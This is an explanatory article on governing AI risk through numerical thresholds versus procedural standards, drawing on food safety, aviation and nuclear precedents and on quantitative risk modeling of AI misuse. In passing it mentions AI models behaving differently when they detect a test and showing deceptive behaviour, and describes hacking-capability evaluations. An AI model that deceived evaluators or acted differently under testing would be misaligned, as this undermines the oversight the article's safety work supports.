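# Measurable Criteria and Procedural Standards in Governing AI Risk

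## What measurable criteria and procedural standards are

Rules meant to limit the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) take two broad forms. A measurable criterion sets a condition in advance and uses a measurement, such as a test score or an estimated probability of harm, to determine whether it is met. A procedural standard specifies how a developer must identify, assess, reduce and report risk, without setting a numerical result. Regulators have long used both forms for food, chemicals and cars, sometimes applying both to the same hazard at once.

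*Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that can grow in ready-to-eat food and often kills the people it infects, is one such hazard. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/2895* (2024), which has applied since 1 July 2026, sets a limit that all five samples from a batch must meet. If the producer has shown the food authority that the bacterium will stay below 100 colony-forming units per gram (roughly, 100 live bacteria) until the end of the shelf life, that is the limit. Otherwise, the laboratory must detect no *Listeria* in 25 grams of any sample. The Commission extended this stricter limit to food already on sale after EU cases rose 15.9% between 2021 and 2022; previously it had covered only food still in the producer's hands. When a batch fails, the producer must withdraw or recall it, according to the Food Safety Authority of Ireland (FSAI)'s guidance to businesses.

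The same producer has a second duty, which sets no numerical limit. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 852/2004* (2004) requires food businesses beyond the farm to run a procedure known as hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The business lists the hazards in its process and identifies the steps where control is essential. A maker of cooked ham might choose the oven and the cold store. For each of these steps, the business sets "critical limits" that separate acceptable from unacceptable, though these need not always be numerical. It then monitors the step and decides what to do if control fails. It must also check regularly that the procedure works, keep records to prove it, and review the procedure if the process changes, such as when the ham maker changes its recipe.

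The two duties depend on each other. When the European Commission first set EU-wide *Listeria* limits in *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2073/2005* (2005), it reasoned that safety comes mainly from prevention, meaning good hygiene and HACCP, and that bacterial counts help verify that prevention works.

### Results, plans and means

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage by requiring the firm to plan for its own risks, monitor them and document what it does. This is the main legal form that procedural standards take. Prescriptive rules, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, intervene at the acting stage and dictate the means, such as a particular type of valve. Performance-based regulation intervenes at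 the output stage by setting the result the firm must reach, and leaves the means to the firm.

A regulator can cap a car's emissions or require every new car to carry a specific type of catalytic converter. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) uses this pair to distinguish a rule about results from a rule about means. The cap leaves engineers free to find a cheaper way to meet it. The converter requirement is probably easier to inspect, but it ties carmakers to one device even after someone invents a better one. A management-based version would require the carmaker to identify the sources of its emissions, choose its own remedies and keep records for inspectors.

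The borders between these kinds of rule are not sharp. Montgomery and colleagues quote an American court's observation in 1988 that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights. The terms are even less clear. According to the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), some professionals call rules that require a safety management programme "performance-based", presumably because such rules leave the technical choices open. But these rules are prescriptive in their own way, since they specify how a firm must manage itself and allow no alternative. Two people who both favour "performance-based" rules for AI may therefore want quite different laws.

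### Three questions that the debate runs together

People debating AI rules often mix up three questions that need separate answers: whether anyone can measure a harm, whether a rule should govern results or conduct, and whether to fix a decision in advance or leave it to judgement.

Whether something can be measured well enough to regulate depends on the state of the science, as food law shows. When the Commission drew up its bacterial limits, its scientific advisers had told it that the data did not support specific limits for two species of *Vibrio*, a bacterium found in seafood, and had recommended codes of hygienic practice instead. For a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, they said that a limit on the finished product was unlikely to reduce the risk to consumers by much, but that guidelines against faecal contamination along the food chain could help. For noroviruses, they found that the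 usual indicator bacteria could not reliably show whether the virus was present. A measurement may therefore be missing, of little use in a rule, or available only for an unreliable stand-in. These obstacles can change with the science, and the Commission expected to set limits for viruses in shellfish once laboratory methods had improved.

The thing measured can also differ from the harm. The *Listeria* limit applies to the number of bacteria, while the harm is illness and death. The National Academies distinguish rules aimed at a single contributor to a problem from rules aimed at the problem itself. American car safety rules mostly address contributors, such as braking and lighting. For fuel economy, the agency that writes those rules sets an average for a maker's whole fleet and doesn't regulate weight or engine size. A regulator who cannot measure the final harm may still be able to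 measure something that leads to it, but the usefulness of that measurement depends on how closely it is linked to the harm.

A rule can govern either results or conduct, and both kinds can set fixed limits or rely on judgement. Montgomery and colleagues report a saying at the US Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." That rule governs results but contains no number, so somebody has to judge afterwards whether a firm obeyed it. Rules about conduct can be entirely rigid. The table shows how the two choices combine, using the *Listeria* limit and examples from the National Academies.

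| | Fixed beforehand | Left largely to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule about results** | No *Listeria* detected in 25 grams of any of five samples | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |
| **Rule about conduct** | Inspect equipment at a defined interval | Analyse threats and run a safety management programme |

Measurable criteria belong in the left-hand column. Procedural standards mostly belong at the bottom right, though they often contain fixed parts such as deadlines. Real rules fall across more than one cell. For example, which of the two *Listeria* limits applies to a batch depends on whether the producer has satisfied the authority about its shelf life, so an official's judgement determines which strict number applies.

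Keeping the questions separate helps prevent some common mistakes in reasoning. A fixed duty to test, report or pause is possible even when nobody can measure a harm, so the lack of a measurement doesn't mean officials should decide every case at their discretion. Even with a good measurement, a numerical limit may not be the best rule, as the advice on *E. coli* shows.

### Where numbers and procedures agree, and where they compete

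Measurable criteria and procedural standards both limit unchecked discretion. A firm that merely promises to be careful gives outsiders nothing to check, and neither does an official who decides case by case without stating reasons. A numerical limit lets a third party repeat the test, and a formal procedure produces records of plans, readings and corrections that an auditor can examine. EU food law, for example, states that HACCP is not a method of self-regulation and should not replace official controls, and it requires businesses to give the authorities evidence that they follow it.

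The dispute is over whether a rule should demand results or a procedure. Suppose one cheesemaker carefully analyses every hazard and still ships a contaminated batch, while another skips the analysis and happens to pass all five samples. A rule about results would penalise only the first, and a rule about procedure only the second. European producers are subject to both rules, so both cheesemakers would be in breach. The National Academies observe that regulators tend to combine management duties with narrower rules aimed at specific sources of risk. People usually disagree about which kind of rule regulators should mainly rely on when they cannot have both, or when one of them works badly.

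A related dispute is over who sets the number. Coglianese and Lazer note that under the American version of HACCP, firms choose the limits at their control points. Such a rule can produce many numbers and still be procedural, because it requires firms to have limits but does not specify what those limits must be. Several AI laws work the same way.

### The vocabulary of AI governance

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually go by the amount of computation used to train the model, which *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes as the most popular approach. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Computation is a rough guide to capability, because better data or a better design can improve a model without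 more computation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore treats it as a first filter for identifying models that need closer study.

That closer study relies on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A tester might, for instance, set a model a series of hacking tasks and record how many it completes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the testing organisation METR, found that developers intend their evaluations to draw out a model's full capabilities, and plan to run them during training, before release and afterwards. The EU expects something similar of the few companies with the most advanced models. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of its code of practice for general-purpose AI treats evaluations as integral to a model's whole life.

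A threshold is a value, chosen in advance, above which a developer must take extra safety measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) separates thresholds by what they measure. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that a regulator or company will accept, for example, less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people (the figures are invented). A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model beyond which stronger safeguards become necessary, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues regard both as ways of deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but they think compute thresholds like California's should only flag models of potential concern.

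A legal definition can be numerical in one part and not in another. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. For likelihood, the statute requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so someone must judge which risks qualify.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. It typically names capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, most of them under no legal duty to do so. SB 53 now requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a framework,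 but leaves each company to define its own capability thresholds. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also deal with safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

### The main positions

Views on how to use these tools fall roughly into four camps, and many people draw on more than one. Some would decide in advance how much risk or capability is acceptable and hold every developer to that limit. Others would regulate mainly through procedures. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) takes this view, arguing that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed limits to be the main safeguard. Sceptics of both approaches fear that where nobody can measure the worst harms, a developer could pass every test, complete every procedure and still cause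 a disaster. Opponents of early regulation would refuse costly rules until someone has measured the harms. They take one side of what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating too soon may entrench ineffective policy, while waiting too long may leave society exposed to serious risks.

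## How a measurable criterion is built, and the case for it

Anyone who wants to hold AI developers to a limit set in advance must decide which harm counts, how probable it is allowed to be, and which model capability would make it that probable. They must then choose a test for that capability, leave a margin for error, and decide what happens when a model exceeds the limit. Few published AI criteria cover all of these steps. A criterion that omits one can look exact and still have no known relation to the harm it is meant to limit.

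### From a harm to a trigger

Building a criterion starts with a harm and a severity, S. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. This threshold is far higher than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's SB 53. The definition also needs limits on time, place and causation. If it covers only harm within twelve months, it excludes a biological weapon that takes three years to develop. Koessler and colleagues suggest that it could cover only direct effects, which would include a criminal's use of a model but not the jobs that AI displaces.

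The next element is the tolerable probability, δ (delta). The criterion is then P(harm ≥ S) ≤ δ, meaning that the chance of a harm at least as bad as S within the stated period must not exceed δ. The right value of δ depends on how much the definition covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The stated limit more than tripled, but the total risk allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million.

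A regulator can also set a different δ for each level of severity. The Dutch nuclear regulator caps the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people at 10⁻⁵/N². The cap is one in 100,000 for ten deaths (N = 1) and one in a billion for a thousand deaths (N = 100). An accident a hundred times as deadly must be ten thousand times less likely, so the rule is deliberately stricter on large accidents than one based only on expected deaths would be.

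Some harms, such as cyberattacks, happen without AI. For these, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase that a model causes, P(harm with the model) − P(harm without it). They want this increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But companies use different baselines for the risk without the model. When OpenAI assesses help with biological weapons, it compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Meta's comparison includes other companies' current frontier models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by an industry body whose members include both companies. The same model could therefore add a lot of risk by one standard and almost none by the other.

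The Forum calls the danger of a moving baseline "risk creep". If the limit is an increase of 0.5 percentage points over the previous level, twenty successive models can each add 0.4 points and pass, while the total rises by eight points. Fixing the baseline at a single year prevents this, but the Forum objects that it could handicap a careful developer whose rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Developers have an obvious interest in that argument, though the competitive pressure is real. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers still had no common practice on this by April 2026.

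Nobody can observe δ in a laboratory, so analysts have to convert the criterion from a probability into an ability that testers can check. They do this with a risk model, which describes step by step how an AI model could contribute to the harm and assigns a probability or range to each step. They use it to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed δ unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster, not how likely that was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* makes much the same criticism two years later.

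The ability then needs a test and a pass mark. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes both for hacking. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once it can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network at least some of the time. The proposal fixes the test software and sets a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads and writes. Without a fixed budget the result would mean little, because raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Testers must also register the number of attempts beforehand.

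The threshold is met if the lower end of a confidence interval around the model's completion rate is above zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval from about 3% to 56%. Anterola and colleagues chose this rule so that one lucky run would not be enough to meet the threshold, but with the method they name (Clopper–Pearson), any success puts the lower end above zero. At 95% confidence, one completion in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%.Raising the required lower end to 1%, for example, would make a second completion necessary.

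Tests can also miss an ability a model has. A model that would complete the attack a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row, and a real attacker may spend more than the tester did. The trigger should therefore sit below the level of ability that would breach δ, by a safety margin. The size of the margin depends on whether it is worse to hold back a safe model or to release a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues advise a wider margin where the harm is irreversible.

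Crossing the threshold must also have a consequence. The strictest is a ban on release until safeguards bring the risk down. A milder rule could require the developer to run deeper tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' frameworks typically work in two stages. Once a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must decide whether it is safe enough to deploy, or to train further, with its safeguards in place. This second decision again depends on judgement, so a developer can have a measurable criterion for when a model needs further review but not for whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI, for instance, asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

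The weakest step is still the one from a probability of harm to a level of ability. Anterola and colleagues intended to start from expected harm, but they did not derive their hacking trigger from it. Their justification is that no model before 2026 had completed the whole attack, and they would keep the trigger even if their harm estimates changed. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they left harm out and proposed watching for a break in the trend of AI progress.

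### What a threshold can measure

A limit can apply at different points between a model's training and a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds outcome thresholds to the familiar limits on compute, capability and risk. An outcome threshold specifies a disaster and the scenarios that could lead to it. The developer tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

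| Threshold | What it measures | How easily | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Easily, and early in development | Small models with dangerous abilities |
| Capability | What a model can do in tests | Fairly easily, and outsiders can repeat the tests | Attackers' numbers and motives, access to the model, society's defences |
| Outcome | Whether a model could enable a named disaster | With difficulty, since it needs scenarios and a comparison with other tools | Disasters for which nobody wrote a scenario |
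| Risk | Estimated probability and severity of harm | Least reliably, for lack of past incidents | Whatever the estimate leaves out |

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on what the threshold measures. OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could cross the first without crossing the second. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds become more specific and easier to quantify when they cover factors such as safeguards and the setting of use as well as capability.

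Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer to the harm itself. A capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless, or one that few attackers could exploit. A risk threshold also lets a company compare different dangers in a common unit. Without that threshold, the company might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster from hacking but insist on 1 in 100,000 for biology (invented figures), without noticing the mismatch. Like the cap on car emissions, a risk threshold also lets the firm choose how to meet it.

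Their main argument against relying on risk estimates is that nobody can yet make them reliably. There are few past incidents, so estimates depend on modelling and expert opinion. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might misuse them, so neither has all the relevant facts. A company that needs a low estimate can exploit this uncertainty to produce one, which is harder to do with capability tests.

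They therefore recommend using both. A company should first define how much risk is acceptable, then use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to decide whether to release a model. The risk estimate would inform the decision but not determine it. If the estimate exceeded the limit while every capability test result was acceptable, the company might, for example, have to tell its board or a regulator. This approach seems sensible, but it depends on translating probabilities into capabilities, the same step that Anterola and colleagues could not complete.

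### The precedents in aviation and nuclear safety

Writers on AI thresholds often cite American aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In the FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), this limit applies to each "catastrophic failure condition" in an aircraft's systems, not to flying as a whole. Such a condition would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

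The figure goes back to the British certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of them came from aircraft systems. That gave a target of 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system causes combined. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that it had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the target, or 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA keeps the 10⁻⁹ figure because aircraft designed under the whole certification system have proved acceptably safe in service.

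The rest of that system matters as much as the number. The binding rule requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and 10⁻⁹ is only guidance on what that means. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and a calculation below 10⁻⁹ does not suffice if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA does not use a probability where it cannot determine one. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for escape equipment, because evacuations happen in too many ways for anyone to calculate the odds. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, it accepts a disciplined development process, which must be more rigorous where a failure would be worse.

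The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines its safety goals by comparison with other dangers. For an average person near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all the other accidents that Americans generally face. For people in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If other accidents killed 5 in every 10,000 people a year, reactor accidents could add at most 5 in every 10 million. The NRC uses these goals, which are not regulations, when deciding whether existing plants need new safety measures. This resembles the indirect role that Koessler and colleagues propose for risk thresholds in AI.

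The NRC also has a figure of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the reactor core, which comes before any harm to the public. In 1998, an advisory committee recommended making this figure a fundamental goal. One argument against this, in the record of the NRC commissioners' votes (2000), is that the agency's mission is to protect public health and the environment, while the safety of the reactor itself is the operator's responsibility. AI regulators face a similar choice between limiting harm and limiting the abilities that come before it.

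Koessler and colleagues report that Britain uses two thresholds for the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such thresholds, a common rule requires the operator to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", stopping only when further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth.

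The American version of that duty, "as low as reasonably achievable", is now in dispute. In 2026 the NRC proposed replacing it in radiation protection with threshold-based requirements, while leaving the dose limits unchanged, according to ASNT's *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul*. The agency complained that people had come to read the duty as a demand for ever lower doses "without a reasonable stopping point", according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), objects that the change would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money. Both sides have a point about fixed limits in general, because a firm under a fixed limit knows when it has done enough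 but has no reason to do more.

These precedents may not fully transfer to AI. The derivation of 10⁻⁹ began with a known accident rate, and AI has no comparable record. A criminal who uses a model can also adapt to safety measures, which aircraft parts can't do. The UK AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brought nuclear, aviation and AI experts together at the AI Action Summit in 2025. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, their account of the meeting (not the paper of the same title by Koessler and colleagues), records doubts about the analogy, as well as the reply that nuclear power was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

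That reply shows that an industry can start work on targets early, but not that anyone could tell whether a plant met them. Even experienced nuclear analysts have struggled with this. In an older critique of their studies, the Union of Concerned Scientists compared two plants built to be identical, Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri. In the studies, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to lead to core damage at Callaway. AI regulators could adopt the FAA's practices, especially its use of specific requirements where nobody can estimate a probability, more easily than its numerical criterion.

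### Why fix the criterion in advance

The strongest argument for deciding beforehand concerns incentives. By the time a model has finished its tests, the developer has spent the money, its rivals may be about to release something similar, and the people judging the risk usually work for the company that would lose by waiting. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies in this position have strong incentives to conclude that the risk is acceptable. If a condition was written before anyone knew which model would meet it, a company that wants to go ahead anyway must openly break or rewrite a commitment, rather than simply judge the risk generously.

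If-then commitments apply this reasoning to AI. In Holden Karnofsky's (2024) version, a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment if necessary. Transformer, a publication about AI, traces the idea to Karnofsky, the researcher Paul Christiano, METR and the British government, among others. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents it as a way to prepare for dangers that models did not yet pose, without slowing the technology unnecessarily. Someone who doubts that a model will ever reach X gives up little by agreeing. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

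A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, describes commitments people might have made in 2020, such as a rule to pause development if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. Models have since met or nearly met these conditions, and the post argues that companies should now pause. The exercise proves little about what anyone would have agreed to in 2020, because the author chose the conditions with hindsight, but it illustrates how easily people can change a threshold they never wrote down.

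Common criteria also make companies comparable. In April 2026 OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for hacking and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so the result triggered no requirements under it. Anterola and colleagues propose a shared limit that both models would have exceeded. They argue that without one, a company with strict, clear thresholds comes under pressure to match a rival whose thresholds are weak or hard to check.

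Enforcement needs the same precision. Several companies' thresholds depend on whether a model gives "meaningful" or "significant" help to someone building a weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) accepts that "meaningful uplift" identifies the right danger, but finds that it lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. An inspector would struggle to prove that a company misapplied the word "meaningful", but could repeat a test with a fixed budget and pass mark. Even so, Anterola and colleagues describe their limit as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable". SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing a shared standard, and no agency has the power to compel the audits that a shared standard would need.

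A published number also gives critics something specific to dispute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores companies on whether they state the risk they will tolerate at least partly as a probability. OpenAI received 10% because it defines severe harm in numbers but never states what probability of that harm it would accept. If it had written "one in 10,000 a year", outsiders could have argued that the figure was too high or asked for the calculation behind it.

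### Who chooses the tolerable level

No measurement can determine δ. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill a thousand people, in which the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Better data would not close that gap, because the regulators weighed deaths, benefits and costs differently. Participants in the OECD workshop warned that a precise probability can conceal such value judgements. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) takes up a question associated with the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, "How safe is safe enough?", and argues that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without a level of risk that society has accepted, which creates only "a veneer of safety".

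The objection is correct about δ, but it is not a reason to leave the number unstated. A company that releases a powerful model accepts some chance of disaster whether or not it writes the figure down, and an unwritten figure is harder to challenge. The objection is a stronger argument against letting developers choose the number. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves can make this decision, and that no major jurisdiction has yet made it for AI. It calls for a structured public process to agree on acceptable failure rates. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set the limit. Even the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, wrote in June 2025 that the final balance of risk and benefit requires public debate and "appropriate governance structures".

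## Turning test results into estimates of harm

Even if a public process settled how much risk to tolerate, somebody would still have to show whether an AI model stays within the limit. A test score isn't enough for this, because it counts tasks or answers rather than victims or financial losses. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a limit that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and another that they should be dishonest less than half the time on a test of dishonesty. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety policies, found that xAI had tied neither limit to a threat scenario. Nobody can tell from these exact limits how much harm a model would cause by answering 1 in 20 restricted questions, or how much harm lowering the rate to 1 in 40 would prevent.

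Risk models are meant to supply that link. For deliberate misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the expected yearly harm into four factors:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × loss per success

An attack usually has several steps, and the attacker must complete all of them. The probability of success is therefore itself the product of each step's probability, given that the previous step worked. Analysts estimate every factor twice, once without the AI system and once with it. The difference between the two results is the harm the system adds.

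### A worked example: email fraud

The figures in this example are invented. A company wants to release an AI model that writes persuasive messages. Under the rule it follows, the company must strengthen its safeguards before release if the model would increase annual losses from one type of email fraud by more than $10 million.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
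| Messages per fraudster per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a recipient replies | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that someone who replies then pays | 1% | 1.5% |
| Loss per payment | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **$2 million** | **$6 million** |

The AI model adds $4 million in losses, which is below the $10 million limit, so the company may release it. Experts use the test results to estimate the reply and payment rates. For example, testers might find that the model can use a stranger's public profile to write a convincing message, and experts would estimate how many more people would reply to such messages. Analysts can also work backwards from the limit to set a capability threshold. If the other figures stay the same, the added loss reaches $10 million when 4% of recipients reply, so the threshold would be the test score at which experts expect a 4% reply rate.

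Suppose that five experts each estimate that there would be 1,000 fraudsters with the AI model. One of them then raises her estimate to 10,000 because she expects easy tools to attract newcomers, which puts the loss added by the model at $58 million a year. The release decision now depends on how the analysts combine the five estimates. The median is still 1,000 fraudsters, so the added loss is still $4 million and the release can go ahead. The mean rises to 2,800 fraudsters and the added loss to $14.8 million, which is over the limit. The analysts could also keep the estimates separate and report a 20% chance that the added loss is $58 million. The rule would then need a maximum acceptable chance of exceeding the limit.

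A tenfold change in the other direction would not affect the decision. If the same expert had said 100, the mean would give an added loss of about $2.9 million, and the company could still go ahead. Her higher estimate would not matter either if the limit were $100 million. A single doubtful number is most dangerous when the estimated loss is already near the limit and the number could be far too low.

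### What a clean test can show

Tests can supply some of these values directly. Suppose the company adds a filter to stop the AI model from writing scam messages. Testers send it n scam requests, and it blocks them all. If the filter fails on each request with probability p, and the requests are independent, the probability of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound, the testers look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

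(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

At 95% confidence, the test cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 3/n, though the filter's true rate may be much lower, or even zero.

To support a limit of one failure in a thousand, the testers need about 3,000 clean trials. For one in a million, they need about three million, which would take almost six years if they ran them one at a time at a minute each. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 trials to support the one-in-a-thousand limit. The approximation is rough when there are very few trials, but the exact equation still works.

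A filter that passes 3,000 trials without a failure may still offer little protection against someone who keeps trying. If it fails once in a thousand requests, a fraudster who sends a thousand different requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and they rarely are. Testers often write a few dozen requests and generate many rewordings of each. If 3,000 requests come from 30 originals, and all the rewordings of an original tend to pass or fail together, the testers effectively have closer to 30 trials than 3,000. The upper bound is then about 10% rather than 0.1%. Grading errors also weaken the bound. If the software that checks the answers catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

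Test conditions also usually differ from those of real use. Fraudsters look for weak points and share the ones they find, while testers must guess at them. The company may later update the AI model or connect it to new tools, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. For this reason, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, calls for failure rates under a "stated operating distribution", meaning a description of the conditions to which the rates apply.

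Srivastava also separates a failure from the harm that may follow. The expected loss from failures is the probability of a failure, times the probability that it leads to harm, times the average severity of that harm. Tests that find no failures limit only the first of these factors. A failure may cause no harm, for example when a scam message gets past the filter but lands in a spam folder. An AI model can also cause harm without any failure, for example by writing an ordinary invoice that a fraudster then sends to the wrong company.

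Nuclear engineers faced the same problem long before AI developers did. The NRC's figure for damage to a reactor core is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and by the 3/n rule, operators would need 30,000 reactor-years without such damage to demonstrate it. In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts instead divide an accident into smaller events, such as a pump failing or an operator missing an alarm, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces the first large-scale use of the method to the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Engineers can observe pumps and valves often enough to calculate failure rates, but most steps in an AI-assisted attack have no comparable record, so analysts have to ask experts for estimates.

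### Asking experts for the missing values

In December 2025 SaferAI, the research organisation behind the four-factor method, published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), one of the first full attempts to do this for AI. The paper presents nine risk models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The researchers chose the nine from the 560 combinations of attacker, target and method that their categories allowed.

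For the baseline without AI, Murray and colleagues relied on incident reports and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and had a security expert review each risk model. To check that reviewers were paying attention, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This small but sensible check shows that an expert can spot a badly wrong number, though the other nine could still be off by an amount that no reviewer would notice.

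The team then linked each factor to one of two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws. Experts saw tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they estimated how likely a given criminal group would be to complete a given step of the attack with help from an AI system that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. These estimates can be used to convert a test score into a probability. They also cover AI systems more capable than any that existed at the time, up to one that solves every task, but not systems more capable than that.

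SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, led the discussion. For every value, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible figure, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two figures. One scenario required 50 sets of these answers from each person, and the process took weeks or months. Human experts therefore covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security experts.

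The team ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, so that the result would reflect the uncertainty in the experts' answers. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and combined the values into a yearly loss. Thousands of runs give a spread of possible losses rather than a single figure. Because each run uses only one expert's answers, an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high totals. Averaging the experts' answers first would remove those totals.

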